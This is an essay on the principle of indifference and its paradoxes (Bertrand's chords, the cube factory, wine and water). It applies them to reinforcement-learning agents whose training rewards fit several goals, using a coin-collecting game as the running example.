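# The principle of indifference and underdetermined objectives in learned systems

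## The principle of indifference and training signals that fit more than one goal

Under the principle of indifference, several possibilities should get equal probabilities if the evidence supports none of them more than the others. Someone who knows only that a die has six faces should give each face a 1/6 probability of landing uppermost. Mathematicians relied on the rule for more than two centuries before it had its present name, and philosophers still dispute whether reason requires it.

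That dispute now extends to machine learning. Engineers train a system by scoring its behaviour, and the scores often fit several goals equally well, though those goals would lead to quite different behaviour after training. An observer who knows only the scores seems to be in much the same position as the person with the die. How similar the two cases are depends on the details of the rule and of training.

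### Laplace's and Keynes's versions

The best-known early statement of the principle comes from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, in an essay that grew out of a 1795 lecture and was translated into English as *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (Laplace, 1902). Laplace held that every event follows necessarily from the state of the universe before it, so probability reflects partly what the person judging knows and partly what that person does not know. To find a probability, he reduced the events to "equally possible" cases, meaning cases about which the judge is equally undecided, and divided the number of favourable cases by the total. One of a die's six faces is an ace, so the probability of throwing an ace is 1/6. With two dice, only one of the thirty-six equally possible cases gives two aces, so the probability is 1/36.

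One of his examples shows how closely this ties probability to information. Of three urns, A, B and C, one holds only black balls and the other two hold only white. Someone who does not know which is which should give probability 1/3 to drawing a black ball from C. If they learn that A holds white balls, the probability should rise to 1/2, and if they then learn that B does too, it should rise to 1, even though urn C has not changed.

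The cases have to form a partition, meaning that they are mutually exclusive and together cover every possibility. The six faces of a die form a partition, but so do "six" and "not six", which are not equally probable, so having a partition is not enough. Jean d'Alembert, an older contemporary of Laplace, mistakenly treated unequal cases as equally probable when he calculated the probability of at least one head in two coin tosses. He counted three cases: heads on the first toss, which makes a second unnecessary; tails and then heads; and tails twice. Two of the three are favourable, so his answer was 2/3. Laplace replied that the first case combines two of the four equally possible sequences, so it has probability 1/2 while the other two have 1/4 each, and the right answer is 3/4. He wrote that when cases are not equally possible, one must first work out how possible each of them is, and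 he called this one of the most delicate points in the theory.

The economist John Maynard Keynes gave the rule its modern name in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921). He credited the rule to James Bernoulli, who had taken an assumption that Pascal and Huygens made tacitly when they solved gambling problems and extended it to other subjects. Earlier writers called it the Principle of Non-Sufficient Reason, a label Keynes thought clumsy. Keynes stated that if there is no known reason to assert one of several alternatives rather than another, the alternatives are equally probable relative to that knowledge. Like Laplace, he attached the probability to a body of evidence, not to the die.

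By Keynes's account, the rule was almost unquestioned at the start of the nineteenth century, largely because of Laplace's prestige. The first protest Keynes knew of came from the English mathematician Leslie Ellis in 1842. In a separate paper on the method of least squares, Ellis wrote that "mere ignorance is no ground for any inference whatever". The logician George Boole held that when we are entirely ignorant of an event, we should represent its probability by the indefinite expression 0/0, not by 1/2. Keynes had some sympathy with the critics. He remarked that, on Laplace's doctrine, the chief qualification for being well informed seemed to be an evenly balanced ignorance. But he did not think experience alone could show when two probabilities are equal, so he tried to repair the rule instead of dropping it. In its bare form, the rule produces contradictions when the same possibilities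 can be described in more than one way, and Keynes added two conditions to prevent them.

Keynes's first condition is that the relevant evidence must be symmetrical, so that whatever relevant thing one knows about one alternative, one knows a corresponding thing about the other. When someone draws from an urn of black and white balls, everybody treats the difference in colour as no reason to expect one colour over the other. But the difference matters a great deal if the black balls are iron, the white ones are tin, and the person drawing uses a magnet. Keynes therefore argued that anyone applying the principle must already have judged the known differences between the alternatives to be irrelevant, and he doubted that any mechanical rule could entirely replace that judgement.

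The second condition is that no alternative in the partition may split into two possible, mutually exclusive alternatives of the same form as the original ones. "The die lands six" meets this condition, but "The die does not land six" doesn't, because it splits into five statements about which face lands up.

Evidential symmetry is the modern term for having evidence that supports no possibility more than another. For an ordinary die, the evidence is symmetrical only if the number of spots makes no difference to how the die falls. Suppose someone learns that the manufacturer drilled out the spots, leaving the six-face slightly lighter than the one-face opposite. Their evidence is no longer symmetrical, so the principle of indifference no longer applies to them.

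### Equal evidence, equal credence, equal chance

Philosophers now usually state the principle in terms of credence, a degree of belief expressed as a number from 0 to 1. *Impermissive Bayesianism*, a paper on how much freedom evidence leaves a rational person in what to believe, uses a credence of 1 in a proposition to represent virtual certainty that it is true. The term makes it easier to distinguish three claims that sound alike.

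Evidence about two possibilities is equal when it supports both equally, and credence is equal when a person is equally confident in both. Under the principle of indifference, a person with equal evidence *ought* to have equal credences. The principle makes no claim about physical chance. Whether the faces of a die have equal chances depends on the die and the way people throw it, and shows up, if at all, in how often each face lands over many throws. Keynes made the point with a die, an example he took from the mathematician Emanuel Czuber. The principle permits someone with no reason to suspect a particular irregularity to treat the faces as equally likely, without knowing that the die is regular or that its faces have come up equally often in the past.

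Laplace worked out a case in which the right credence differs from the chance. A coin is biased so that one side has a chance of 11/20 and the other 9/20, but nobody knows which side it favours. The evidence is symmetrical between heads and tails, so the right credence in heads on the first toss is 1/2, even though everyone knows that the chance of heads is not 1/2. The bias does affect the right credence about two tosses. The chance of two heads is 121/400 if the coin favours heads and 81/400 if it favours tails. These average to 101/400, slightly more than the 100/400 for a fair coin. A first head is some evidence that the coin favours heads, so it raises the credence in a second head to 101/200. Laplace observed that, in general, an unknown constant cause makes repetition of the same result more probable, even when it leaves a single result at even odds.

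The step from equal evidence to equal credence is also open to challenge. Keynes believed that some pairs of probabilities cannot be compared, meaning that neither is greater and they are not equal. If he was right, having no reason to call two probabilities unequal does not make them equal, and the principle needs more support than the fact that it sounds plausible.

### How training can leave the goal open

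A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. In a network that plays a video game, the input is the picture on the screen and the output is a probability for each button. Training begins with random weights. When engineers have correct answers, the training program measures the error between the network's output and the correct answer, then shifts every weight slightly to reduce it. When they have only a reward, the network plays, and the program records the reward and shifts the weights so that button presses that tended to precede high reward become more probable. If training goes well, after many such steps the network earns a lot of reward on the training levels.

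The program never writes a goal into the weights. When we attribute a goal to a trained network, we are summarising its behaviour. We mean that its outputs steer competently towards some result in a wide range of situations, including new ones. But the reward depends only on what the network does in the situations that come up during training. Two settings of the weights that lead to the same button presses in all of those situations therefore earn the same reward, even if they would lead to very different behaviour elsewhere.

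Inductive bias, a learning method's tendency to prefer some of the solutions that fit its data over others, determines which of the well-scoring solutions training reaches. For example, infinitely many curves pass through three points on a straight line. A program that can draw only straight lines will return the line, while one that can also draw other curves may return a curve that swings between the points. In a neural network, the bias comes from factors such as the arrangement of the connections, the size of the initial weights and the size of each training step. Engineers often do not know in advance which solutions it will favor.

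The running example here is a simple game in which an agent, meaning a system that chooses actions, starts at the left end of a level, runs and jumps past obstacles, and earns a reward of 1 when it touches a coin, which ends the level. The obstacles change from level to level, but the coin is always at the right end. An agent that pursues the coin and an agent that simply heads right will therefore both earn the full reward. Adding more levels of the same sort does not distinguish the two goals, because the coin is in the same place in every level.

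This training signal is an underdetermined objective: it fits two or more goals which call for different behaviour outside training. More exactly, a goal fits the signal if an agent that pursued it competently would earn full reward on every training level, and the objective is underdetermined if two goals fit but some level outside training would set them at odds. A level with the coin on a ledge halfway along, off the direct route, is enough. One agent climbs to the ledge. The other runs past underneath. (A coin lying on the direct route would be a poor test, because the agent that heads right would pick it up on the way.)

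If the designers want the agent to collect coins, "get the coin" is the intended goal and "go right" is a proxy goal. A proxy goal is an unintended goal that calls for the same behaviour as the intended one in nearly all training situations. Rare exceptions make little difference to the reward. If the coin were elsewhere in one training level out of ten thousand, an agent that always headed right could still earn 99.99 per cent of the available reward. Which goal is the proxy depends entirely on what the designers want. If they had wanted an agent that runs to the far end, with the coin as decoration, "get the coin" would be the proxy, and the reward record would be exactly the same.

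Keynes's two conditions prevent us from applying the principle of indifference at once and giving each goal a credence of 1/2. First, "get the coin" and "go right" do not form a partition, because the reward also fits other goals, such as reaching the far wall, or heading for the coin when it is on the screen and going right when it is not. Second, the reward record is symmetrical, but the observer's whole evidence may not be. The network has to pick out the coin, which is a small patch of the picture, whereas pressing the button for "right" helps at almost every moment of every level. Whether this difference affects what the network learns is a question like the one about the magnet and the iron balls, and we cannot answer it from the reward record alone.

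Laplace's biased coin example also applies to training. Suppose an observer is sure that inductive bias produces the same outcome every time engineers repeat the training, but has no idea which outcome, and gives even odds to just these two goals. The observer's credence that one run will produce an agent that goes right is 1/2. The credence that two runs will both produce one is also 1/2, whereas the probability of two heads from a fair coin is 1/4. The observer should expect even a thousand runs to all have the same result. Even odds on a single network are therefore compatible with a training process whose result has no randomness. To learn the actual frequencies, one has to train networks and test them with the coin moved, as researchers have done.

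### What was learned, and what to do

An observer of the coin game may want to know which goal the network has learned. Once training is over, the answer is a fact about the weights, just as the result of a die roll is a fact once the die has landed under a cup. The observer's task is to find the right credence in each possible goal, using the network's design, the results of similar training runs and, most directly, a test with the coin in a new place.

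A designer may instead be unsure which goal is the *right* one, and so may an agent that has to act on an ambiguous record of rewards. This uncertainty is about what people want, or ought to want, so inspecting the network's weights cannot remove it. An observer might know that an agent moves to the right without knowing whether its designers wanted that. The rewards are evidence about the learned goal because they shaped the network, and about the intended goal because the designers' wishes shaped the rewards.

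Credences alone also do not determine what an agent should do. Suppose an agent is in a level with the coin at the left-hand end. Given the training record, it has credence 1/2 that its designers want it to get the coin and 1/2 that they want it to reach the far right. It would lose 10 points by going right mistakenly, 100 by going left mistakenly, and 1 by stopping to ask. The expected loss is 5 points for going right, 50 for going left and 1 for asking, so the agent should ask. If it cannot ask, it should go right, even though its credences are still equal.

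## How redescribing the possibilities changes the probabilities

Keynes added his two conditions because the principle of indifference contradicts itself without them, as one of his examples shows. Suppose we know that a man comes from France, Ireland or Great Britain, but not which. Indifference over the three countries gives France a probability of 1/3. But Ireland and Great Britain make up the British Isles, so we can also say that he comes from either France or the British Isles. Indifference over those two cases gives France 1/2, although our evidence about the man is the same. In *Ignorance and Indifference*, Norton (2006) attributes the contradiction to additivity, the law that the probability of a whole equals the sum of the probabilities of its separate parts. If the three countries are equally probable, the British Isles must be twice as probable as France.

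Goals can be split just as easily. Suppose an observer of the coin game gives probability 1/2 to "get the coin" and 1/2 to "go right", then splits "go right" into "keep moving right" and "reach the far wall". If the three goals get equal probability, "get the coin" falls to 1/3. If another observer instead splits "get the coin" into "touch the coin" and "touch anything yellow", "go right" falls to 1/3, even though neither observer has learned anything about the network.

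Keynes's second condition rules out "the British Isles" as a case, because it splits into two countries. A natural extension is to divide the possibilities until they can't be divided further, and apply the principle only to the resulting cases. That works for d'Alembert's two coin tosses, but Norton points out in *Problems for Probability* that this is because of how people toss coins. If the two coins are in a collector's display, one head and one tail may be close to certain, because the collector wants to show both sides.

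Many questions also have no finest division into cases. We can divide the visible spectrum, for example, into ever narrower bands of colour. We might then give equal probability to equal ranges of wavelength, but light also has a frequency. Wavelengths from 400 to 500 nanometres cover 150 terahertz of frequency, while those from 600 to 700 cover only about 70. Anyone who gives these two wavelength ranges equal probability is therefore not giving equal probability to equal ranges of frequency.

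Even a small, finite set of possibilities can be divided in two equally natural ways that give conflicting probabilities. Norton describes a diamond-shaped board of thirteen squares, in rows of 1, 3, 5, 3 and 1. Someone has picked a square, and we do not know how. Indifference over the five rows gives 1/5 to the top row and 1/5 to the bottom row, each of which is a single square. Both squares are in the middle column, so that column has a probability of at least 2/5. But indifference over the five columns gives it 1/5. A quarter turn of the board swaps rows and columns, so we have no reason to prefer either division. Giving each square a probability of 1/13 avoids the contradiction, but then neither the rows nor the columns are equally probable.

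### Cubes and chords

This problem is easier to produce with continuous quantities, and harder to fix. Bas van Fraassen (1989), in *Indifference*, a chapter on symmetry and probability, imagines a factory that makes iron cubes with sides of up to 2 cm. If we know nothing else about the factory, what is the probability that a cube it makes has a side of at most 1 cm?

| Quantity | Possible range | Range for a side of at most 1 cm | Probability under indifference |
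|---|---|---|---|
| Side | 0 to 2 cm | 0 to 1 cm | 1/2 |
| Area of a face | 0 to 4 cm² | 0 to 1 cm² | 1/4 |
| Volume | 0 to 8 cm³ | 0 to 1 cm³ | 1/8 |

Every cube with a side of at most 1 cm has a face of at most 1 cm² and a volume of at most 1 cm³, and vice versa. The three rows therefore describe exactly the same cubes, but the principle gives them three different probabilities.

Which quantity seems basic depends on how the cubes are made. Length may seem basic, with area and volume derived from it, but if a factory poured varying amounts of iron and shaped each into a cube, volume would seem basic instead. Norton thinks it far-fetched that a mathematical property could make one quantity the only one to which indifference properly applies. He adds that the paradox would return for anyone who didn't know which quantity had that property.

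Keynes hoped that his second condition would also cover continuous quantities. He proposed dividing a line into equal stretches and treating each as one alternative. Ramsey (1922), in *Mr Keynes on Probability*, objected that this method applies both to a substance's density and to its specific volume, which is the volume per unit of mass, or 1 divided by the density. If the density is between 1 and 3, applying the method to density gives a probability of 1/2 that the density is below 2. Applying it to specific volume, which is then between 1/3 and 1, gives the same outcome a probability of 3/4, because a density below 2 means a specific volume above 1/2, and that covers three quarters of the range.

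The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand published the most famous case in the late 1880s. He asked how probable it is that a random chord of a circle is longer than one side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle. Each side of the triangle is half a radius from the centre, as Norton shows in *Bertrand's Geometrical Paradoxes*. Chords get shorter as they get further from the centre, so a chord is longer than the side exactly when its midpoint is less than half a radius from the centre.

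Bertrand gave three solutions:

- **From the endpoints, 1/3.** Turn the triangle until one corner meets one end of the chord. The corners cut the circumference into three equal arcs, and the chord is longer than the side only if its other end is on the arc opposite that corner. If the other end is equally likely to be anywhere on the circumference, the probability is 1/3.
- **From a point on a radius, 1/2.** Pick any radius, pick a point on it, and draw the chord through that point at right angles to the radius. The chord is longer than the side if the point is on the inner half of the radius.
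- **From the midpoint, 1/4.** Every point inside the circle, except the centre, is the midpoint of exactly one chord. The chord is longer than the side if its midpoint falls inside a smaller circle with half the radius, which has a quarter of the area.

In a circle of radius 1, let *d* be the chord's distance from the centre. The probability that *d* is at most *x* is (2/π) arcsin *x* with the endpoint method, *x* with the radius method and *x*² with the midpoint method. At *x* = 1/2, these probabilities are 1/3, 1/2 and 1/4. The radius method spreads probability evenly over *d* and the midpoint method spreads it evenly over *d*², which is the same difference as between using side and face area for the cubes.

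Nicholas Shackel (2007), in *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference*, tries to exclude the midpoint method because it assigns every diameter to a single point, the centre. The method therefore gives the set of all diameters a probability of zero, although together they cover the entire disc. This objection seems to exclude the radius method too, since a point picked at random on a radius also has zero probability of landing exactly on the centre. Even if the objection excluded only the midpoint method, the two remaining methods would still disagree.

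*The Principles of Probability* (2025) proves that indifference is consistent with every answer to Bertrand's question from 0 to 1, not only the ones he gave. On that book's account, the principle requires only that turning the circle does not change the probabilities. Turning a chord does not change its distance from the centre, so this requirement allows any distribution of distances.

### Wine and water, and trade-offs between goals

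The mathematician Richard von Mises devised a case in which neither of two descriptions looks more basic. A glass contains only wine and water, and the ratio of wine to water is somewhere between 1/3 and 3. The problem is to find the probability that the ratio is at most 2.

The ratio of wine to water ranges from 1/3 to 3, which is a length of 8/3, and the part up to 2 has length 5/3. Indifference over this ratio therefore gives a probability of (5/3) ÷ (8/3) = 5/8 that there is at most twice as much wine as water. The ratio of water to wine also ranges from 1/3 to 3. If there is at most twice as much wine as water, this ratio is at least 1/2, and the part from 1/2 to 3 has length 5/2. Indifference over the ratio of water to wine therefore gives the same event a probability of (5/2) ÷ (8/3) = 15/16.

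With the cubes, one could argue that length is more basic than volume. In the wine and water problem, swapping the words "wine" and "water" leaves the problem unchanged, so there is no reason to prefer one ratio over the other. Norton, who uses a range from 1/2 to 2, considers this the strongest form of the paradox because the symmetry that seemed to justify each uniform distribution also counts against both. If swapping the words changes nothing, "more wine than water" and "more water than wine" should each have probability 1/2. But when the ratio can range from 1/3 to 3, indifference over the ratio of wine to water gives "more wine" a probability of 3/4, while indifference over the ratio of water to wine gives it 1/4.

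The symmetry also doesn't determine the answer to the original question, which was how probable it is that the ratio of wine to water is at most 2. A uniform distribution over wine's share of the glass, which ranges from 1/4 to 3/4, respects the symmetry. It gives "more wine than water" the desired probability of 1/2, and it gives 5/6 for the original question. Other distributions also respect the symmetry but give different answers to that question.

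The same arithmetic applies to an agent that has to trade one goal against another. Suppose the designers of the coin game care about both coins and distance covered to the right, but the agent can tell from its training only that a coin is worth between a third of a screen of distance and three screens. In a new level, fetching a coin would mean giving up two screens of distance, so the detour is a mistake if a coin is worth less than that. Indifference over how many screens a coin is worth makes the probability of a mistake 5/8, while indifference over how many coins a screen is worth makes it 15/16.

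These numbers can lead to different actions. An agent that makes the detour whenever it has at least 1/4 credence that the coin is worth the detour will go if its credence is 3/8 and stay if it is 1/16. The choice of description also matters for an agent that acts on averages. If it is indifferent over screens per coin, a coin is worth 5/3 of a screen on average, so it should give up one screen to get a coin. If it is indifferent over coins per screen, a coin is worth only about 0.82 of a screen on average, so it should not.

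An agent that has settled on one distribution must still choose a unit. Suppose it is certain that a coin is worth either 1/3 of a screen or 3 screens, and gives each possibility probability 1/2. A coin is then worth 5/3 screens on average, but a screen is also worth 5/3 coins on average, so each seems to be worth more than the other. People who compare the welfare of humans and other animals face the same puzzle. *Solution to the two envelopes problem for moral weights*, an essay on that comparison, argues for holding the value of human welfare fixed, because people understand the value of welfare from their own experience. This tends to give animals more priority than holding the value of animal welfare fixed would.

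The forum post *the moral two envelopes problem and the moral weights* reports a more pessimistic view from the writer Brian Tomasik. He holds that numbers from different moral theories have no common unit, so nobody can average them. If he is right, an agent unsure which of two scoring rules its designers would endorse could not simply average the scores.

### Why a uniform distribution does not stay uniform

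A uniform distribution gives equal probability to intervals of equal length. It stays uniform when a new description keeps equal intervals equal, as the change from centimetres to inches does. Such a change is linear, meaning it multiplies every value by a constant and may add another constant. Squaring is not linear, and it turns the equally long intervals from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 2 into the intervals from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 4, which have lengths 1 and 3.

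For a general formula we need the probability density, which is the probability per unit of length near a given value. Suppose *x* has density *p*(*x*), and *y* is another quantity that determines *x* and that *x* determines. Then the density of *y* is

*q*(*y*) = *p*(*x*) · |d*x*/d*y*|.

The last factor measures how much *x* changes when *y* changes slightly. If *y* is a linear function of *x*, this factor is constant, so a flat *p* gives a flat *q*. If *x* is the ratio of wine to water, indifference gives *p*(*x*) = 3/8 throughout the range. The ratio of water to wine is *y* = 1/*x*, so the factor is 1/*y*² and the density of *y* is 3/(8*y*²). This density is 27/8 at *y* = 1/3 and 1/24 at *y* = 3. Indifference about the ratio of wine to water therefore makes the density of the inverse ratio 81 times as high at one end of its range as at the other.

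Some distributions give the same probabilities under more redescriptions than the uniform distribution does. The log-uniform distribution spreads probability evenly over the logarithm of a quantity, so the intervals from 1 to 10 and from 10 to 100 get the same probability. Squaring, cubing or inverting a quantity multiplies its logarithm by a constant, which cancels out when we calculate a probability. Van Fraassen shows that this resolves the cube factory problem if we exclude cubes with sides close to zero. If the sides are between 1 and 3 cm, the probability that a side is at most 2 cm is log 2 / log 3, or about 0.63, and the calculation with face areas between 1 and 9 cm² gives the same result. In the glass of wine and water, the ratio of wine to water and the ratio of water to wine both give log 6 / log 9, or about 0.82, for the original question.

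The conflict returns when the redescription involves addition, as Peter Milne showed in work that van Fraassen discusses. Wine's share of the glass, for example, is the amount of wine divided by the sum of wine and water. If the ratio of wine to water is log-uniform, the probability that wine makes up at most half the glass is 1/2, but if wine's share is log-uniform between 1/4 and 3/4, that probability is about 0.63.

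No probability distribution stays the same under every redescription. Norton proves this for an unknown quantity *x* between 0 and 1, using only redescriptions that undo themselves when applied twice, so that neither description has priority. One of them replaces *x* with 1 − *x*. If our probabilities stay the same, *x* is as likely to be at most 0.5 as to be at least 0.5. Another replaces *x* with 1 − √(2*x* − *x*²), which turns 0.5 into about 0.134. If our probabilities stay the same here too, *x* is as likely to be at most 0.5 as to be at least 0.134. Together, these conditions imply that *x* has no chance of being between 0.134 and 0.5. Repeating the argument from other starting points leaves no probability anywhere in the range. A critic could fairly object that nobody has a reason to describe anything by 1 − √(2*x* − *x*²), but would then be conceding that some descriptions matter more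 than others.

Shackel points out that we need a measure, which is a rule for how large each set of possibilities is, to apply the principle to a continuous range. We can then give equal probabilities to sets of equal size. Lengths and areas have familiar measures, but the set of chords has no natural one, and each of Bertrand's solutions uses a measure taken from something else.

Averaging over all the ways of drawing a chord does not supply the missing measure. In 2014 Massimiliano Sassoli de Bianchi and Diederik Aerts proposed to specify the object thrown at the circle and then take such an average. A long stick gives 1/2, two pebbles marking the endpoints give 1/3, and one pebble marking the midpoint gives 1/4. In *Invariant universal averages and Bertrand's paradox*, Sassoli de Bianchi (2026) defends the proposal against Shackel's objections. He divides the range of possible positions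 into cells of equal length and shows that any average that treats all the cells alike gives the uniform distribution. But he also proves that no probability measure stays the same under both rearranging equal cells and arbitrarily stretching or shrinking them. He concludes that a physical model of the thing thrown has to determine which cells are equal. The proposal therefore helps people who know that a stick was thrown, but people who know only that the chord is "random" still have nothing to average over.

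### What the paradoxes refute

Bertrand said of his three answers, in Norton's translation, "None of the three is wrong, none is correct, the question is badly posed". Many later writers have agreed and have asked for more detail about how the chord was drawn. Van Fraassen replies that this response gives up the principle. The principle was meant to give a definite answer to an incompletely described problem, and we would not need it if somebody had already told us which quantity to treat as uniform. His reply is convincing against anyone who claims that ignorance alone fixes a probability, but less so against someone who uses the principle only when background knowledge singles out a partition, as it does for an ordinary die.

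Buffon's needle, an eighteenth-century problem, shows how well the principle can work when applied to suitable quantities. Someone drops a needle on a floor marked with parallel lines two needle-lengths apart. If the distance from the needle's point to the nearest line and the needle's angle are independent and uniform, the needle crosses a line with probability 1/π, or about 0.32, and repeated experiments closely match this. Van Fraassen notes that we could instead treat as uniform how far the needle extends towards or away from the line, which gives 1/4. If we rotate the lines on the floor, a uniform distribution over the angle stays uniform but one over this extension does not, which is a reason to prefer the angle. But whether real needles land at all angles equally often depends on the needles and the floor, so our ignorance of the angle cannot guarantee that they do.

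The paradoxes refute the unrestricted rule that cases we cannot tell apart by our evidence get equal probabilities, however we describe them. More exactly, they show that three claims cannot all be true: evidential symmetry always requires equal credences, our evidence is symmetrical on each of the competing descriptions, and a rational person has one probability for each event, whatever words describe it. They do not show which claim to reject. E. T. Jaynes restricted indifference to a description chosen by the symmetries of the problem. Roger White questions whether the evidence is really balanced on all the descriptions at once. Norton keeps the principle but denies that a state of complete ignorance is a probability distribution.

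## The case for equal credence when evidence is balanced

In *Evidential Symmetry and Mushy Credence* (2010), Roger White argues that critics of the principle of indifference have been careless about its condition that the evidence be balanced. He holds that the evidence cannot be balanced in all the ways the factory puzzle requires, so the puzzle does not show that balanced evidence can call for unequal credences.

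### Where the contradiction begins

White's version of the factory makes thin square plates instead of cubes. Novack, in *A Defense of the Principle of Indifference*, describes a visitor who learns only that the next plate will have a side of up to 2 inches. The contradiction then takes five steps:

1. The evidence is balanced between a side under 1 inch and a side over 1 inch.
2. The evidence is also balanced between an area under 1 square inch and an area from 1 to 2 square inches.
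3. A plate has a side under 1 inch exactly when it has an area under 1 square inch, so these are the same possibility.
4. Evidential symmetry is transitive: if the evidence is balanced between X and Y, and between Y and Z, it is balanced between X and Z. The evidence is therefore balanced between an area from 1 to 2 square inches and a side over 1 inch.
5. A plate with a side over 1 inch has an area from 1 to 4 square inches. The evidence is therefore balanced between an area from 1 to 2 and an area from 1 to 4.

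The last step is absurd. The wider range includes every plate in the narrower one, and the visitor has not ruled out areas from 2 to 4, so the evidence must favour the wider range.

None of the five steps refers to credence. The contradiction appears before anyone applies the principle of indifference, so giving up the principle would not remove it. White concludes that step 1 or step 2 is false. For example, if the evidence is balanced over equal ranges of side length, the four area ranges 0–1, 1–2, 2–3 and 3–4 should get probabilities of about 0.50, 0.21, 0.16 and 0.13, and the principle should not be used to make them equal.

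This defence is attractive because White need not show that length is more basic than area, or wine than water. But it leaves open which of the two judgements the visitor should drop, and Novack thinks it requires White to give up too much. Supporters of the principle of indifference usually also believe that someone who knows nothing bearing on which of two claims is true has balanced evidence between them. White has to deny this, since the visitor knows nothing that favours short sides over long ones or small areas over large ones. Novack adds that reasons a person cannot access are no help in deciding what to believe. Sherlock Holmes, for example, does not reason badly when he overlooks DNA he had no means of detecting.

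If steps 3 to 5 are sound, White's argument shows that the visitor has made a mistake somewhere, so the factory case doesn't refute the principle of indifference. But the visitor still has no reason to prefer sides to areas, and so can't use the principle to set a credence.

### Equal support and incomparable support

The philosopher Martin Smith objects to the fourth step. Evidence can fail to favour either of two claims because it supports both equally, or because its support for one cannot be compared with its support for the other. Keynes allowed for probabilities that cannot be compared, and Smith argues that such probabilities make evidential symmetry intransitive.

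Someone about to draw a marble from an urn, with no idea what colours it contains, has no more reason to expect black than white, or white than black. The same seems true of black and white-7, Smith's name for one exact shade of white. If symmetry were transitive, the evidence would then be balanced between white and white-7. But every white-7 marble is white, and a white marble may be some other shade. The evidence therefore favours white over white-7, so black cannot have the same support as both.

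Black covers more of the range of possible colours than white-7 does, but Smith doubts that this gives black more support, because nothing suggests that the marbles in the urn are spread evenly over that range.

If Smith is right, both of the visitor's judgements about the plates can be true, since "balanced" may only mean "incomparable". But this does not solve the problem for the general form of the principle, because credences are numbers and equality between numbers is transitive. A rule that assigns equal credences whenever evidence is incomparable will therefore lead to the same contradiction, now between credences. Smith sees a basic conflict between the principle and the idea of incomparable evidence.

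His reply seems to succeed against the principle as a rule about ignorance, but it is much weaker against a narrower rule that requires equal credences only when the support is equal. One can often tell equal support from ignorance by widening one of the alternatives slightly and checking whether it then has more support than the other. Suppose a prize is behind one of three doors. If the evidence supports door 1 and door 2 equally, it should support "door 2 or door 3" more than door 1, and it plainly does. The evidence about the marbles does not pass this test, because it is far from clear that "white-7 or white-8" has more support than black.

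Novack also rejects transitivity, but for a different reason. In Novack's example, a witness to a robbery glimpses the getaway car, and the police show them a long row of colour samples, each of which looks the same as its neighbours. The witness has no more reason to pick any sample than the one next to it, yet clearly has more reason to pick the first than the thousandth. Smith thinks this example does little to weaken White's argument, which relies on transitivity only in the factory case, where no one has to compare shades too similar to tell apart.

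Novack concedes that the example isn't enough, because a weaker assumption also causes problems. Suppose a murder suspect has fled to England, Scotland, France or Belgium. Someone who favours neither France nor England over the other should, it seems, favour Great Britain over France. Novack denies that reason always requires this. A person may suspend judgement about whether Bertrand Russell wore a blue sweater, a red sweater or any blue top on his fortieth birthday, although the last claim covers more possibilities than the first.

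This saves the principle by weakening it. Novack's version requires only that a person's beliefs not favour either possibility, and he accepts that this means giving up the view that beliefs should obey the laws of probability. A gambler, or an agent weighing the losses from two mistakes, needs numbers that this version does not provide. Eva, in *Principles of Indifference*, also drops numbers and restates the principle as a rule about which possibilities a person is more confident in. He considers two restatements, one of which leads to plainly irrational states of mind, while the other is consistent but available only if people need not rank every pair of possibilities.

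### What a critic of the principle has to accept

The principle also has consequences for the dispute between permissivism, which holds that the same evidence can license different credences, and uniqueness, which holds that it licenses only one. Novack's versions of these views concern only which of two incompatible claims someone leans towards, if either. In his version of uniqueness, the evidence requires exactly one of three attitudes: leaning towards the first claim, leaning towards the second, or leaning towards neither.

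Suppose the evidence is balanced between two suspects, Ann and Bob, only one of whom can be guilty. Someone who denies the principle of indifference holds that, in at least one case like this, a detective may rationally lean towards one suspect, say Ann. Novack adds a premise he calls evenhandedness, which says that the detective may lean towards Ann only if he may also lean towards Bob. Anything that justified treating the suspects differently would be a reason to believe one guilty rather than the other, and the detective has no such reason. On this view, then, he may lean towards either, which is an extreme kind of permissivism because it allows opposite opinions on the same evidence.

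Conversely, if the detective may lean either way, the principle is false, because it requires leaning neither way. Given evenhandedness, denying the principle is therefore equivalent to accepting extreme permissivism, so anyone who rejects the principle because of the factory puzzle must also accept extreme permissivism.

It is less clear how much this should worry a critic. *Impermissive Bayesianism* describes a mind that has just come into existence with no evidence, and asks what credence it should have that several thousand chickens are nearby. It is hard to believe that reason requires 0.1, 0.7, or any other particular number. But many people feel that someone who knows only that a prize is behind one of three doors should have a credence of exactly 1/3 in each.

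A permissivist can also allow several sets of starting credences without allowing all of them. A person who knows only that an event has a 50 per cent chance should have a credence of 1/2 in it, and a permissivist can accept this and similar constraints. "Extreme" in Novack's sense describes the direction of the permitted leans, not their size, so a critic might allow the detective any credence in Ann's guilt from 0.45 to 0.55. Nor does permissivism let people change their minds at will. If they update by the standard Bayesian rule, their earlier credences and the new evidence together determine their later ones.

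A critic who calls a lean towards Ann reasonable must say the same of a lean towards Bob. Two engineers with the same balanced evidence about a network could then bet heavily on opposite goals. If the critic put no limit on the size of the leans, they would have to say that neither engineer had reasoned badly.

### Arguments for equal credences

The defence so far has been that the paradoxes do not refute the principle, but White also argues from statistics that it is true. Someone who knows that 9/10 of the balls in an urn are black, and has no other relevant evidence, should have a credence of 9/10 that a ball drawn from it is black. White applies the same reasoning to propositions. If a ball must be either black or white, one of the two propositions "it is black" and "it is white" is true. Half of them are therefore true, so someone with no other evidence should give each a credence of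 1/2.

Wilcox defends the principle in *An Argument for the Principle of Indifference and Against the Wide Interval View* but rejects this argument for it. If we know that 9/10 of the balls are black, that share overrides the fact that half of the two propositions are true. Shares of actual balls therefore constrain credence in a way that shares of propositions do not, and a critic can accept the rule for balls alone. The share of true propositions also depends on the partition, falling from a half to a third if we list "it is pure white" and "it is off-white" separately.

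Wilcox relies on a thought experiment instead. Each ball in one urn may be black or white, and each ball in a second urn may be any of ten colours, including black and white. You don't know the proportions in either urn or how the person who filled them chooses colours. You draw one ball from the urn of your choice and win a million dollars if it is black. Most people would choose the first urn, and Wilcox thinks they are right to, because we should be less confident in any particular colour when more colours are possible. He uses this judgement against the wide-interval view, on which someone this ignorant should have no definite credence in drawing black from either urn.

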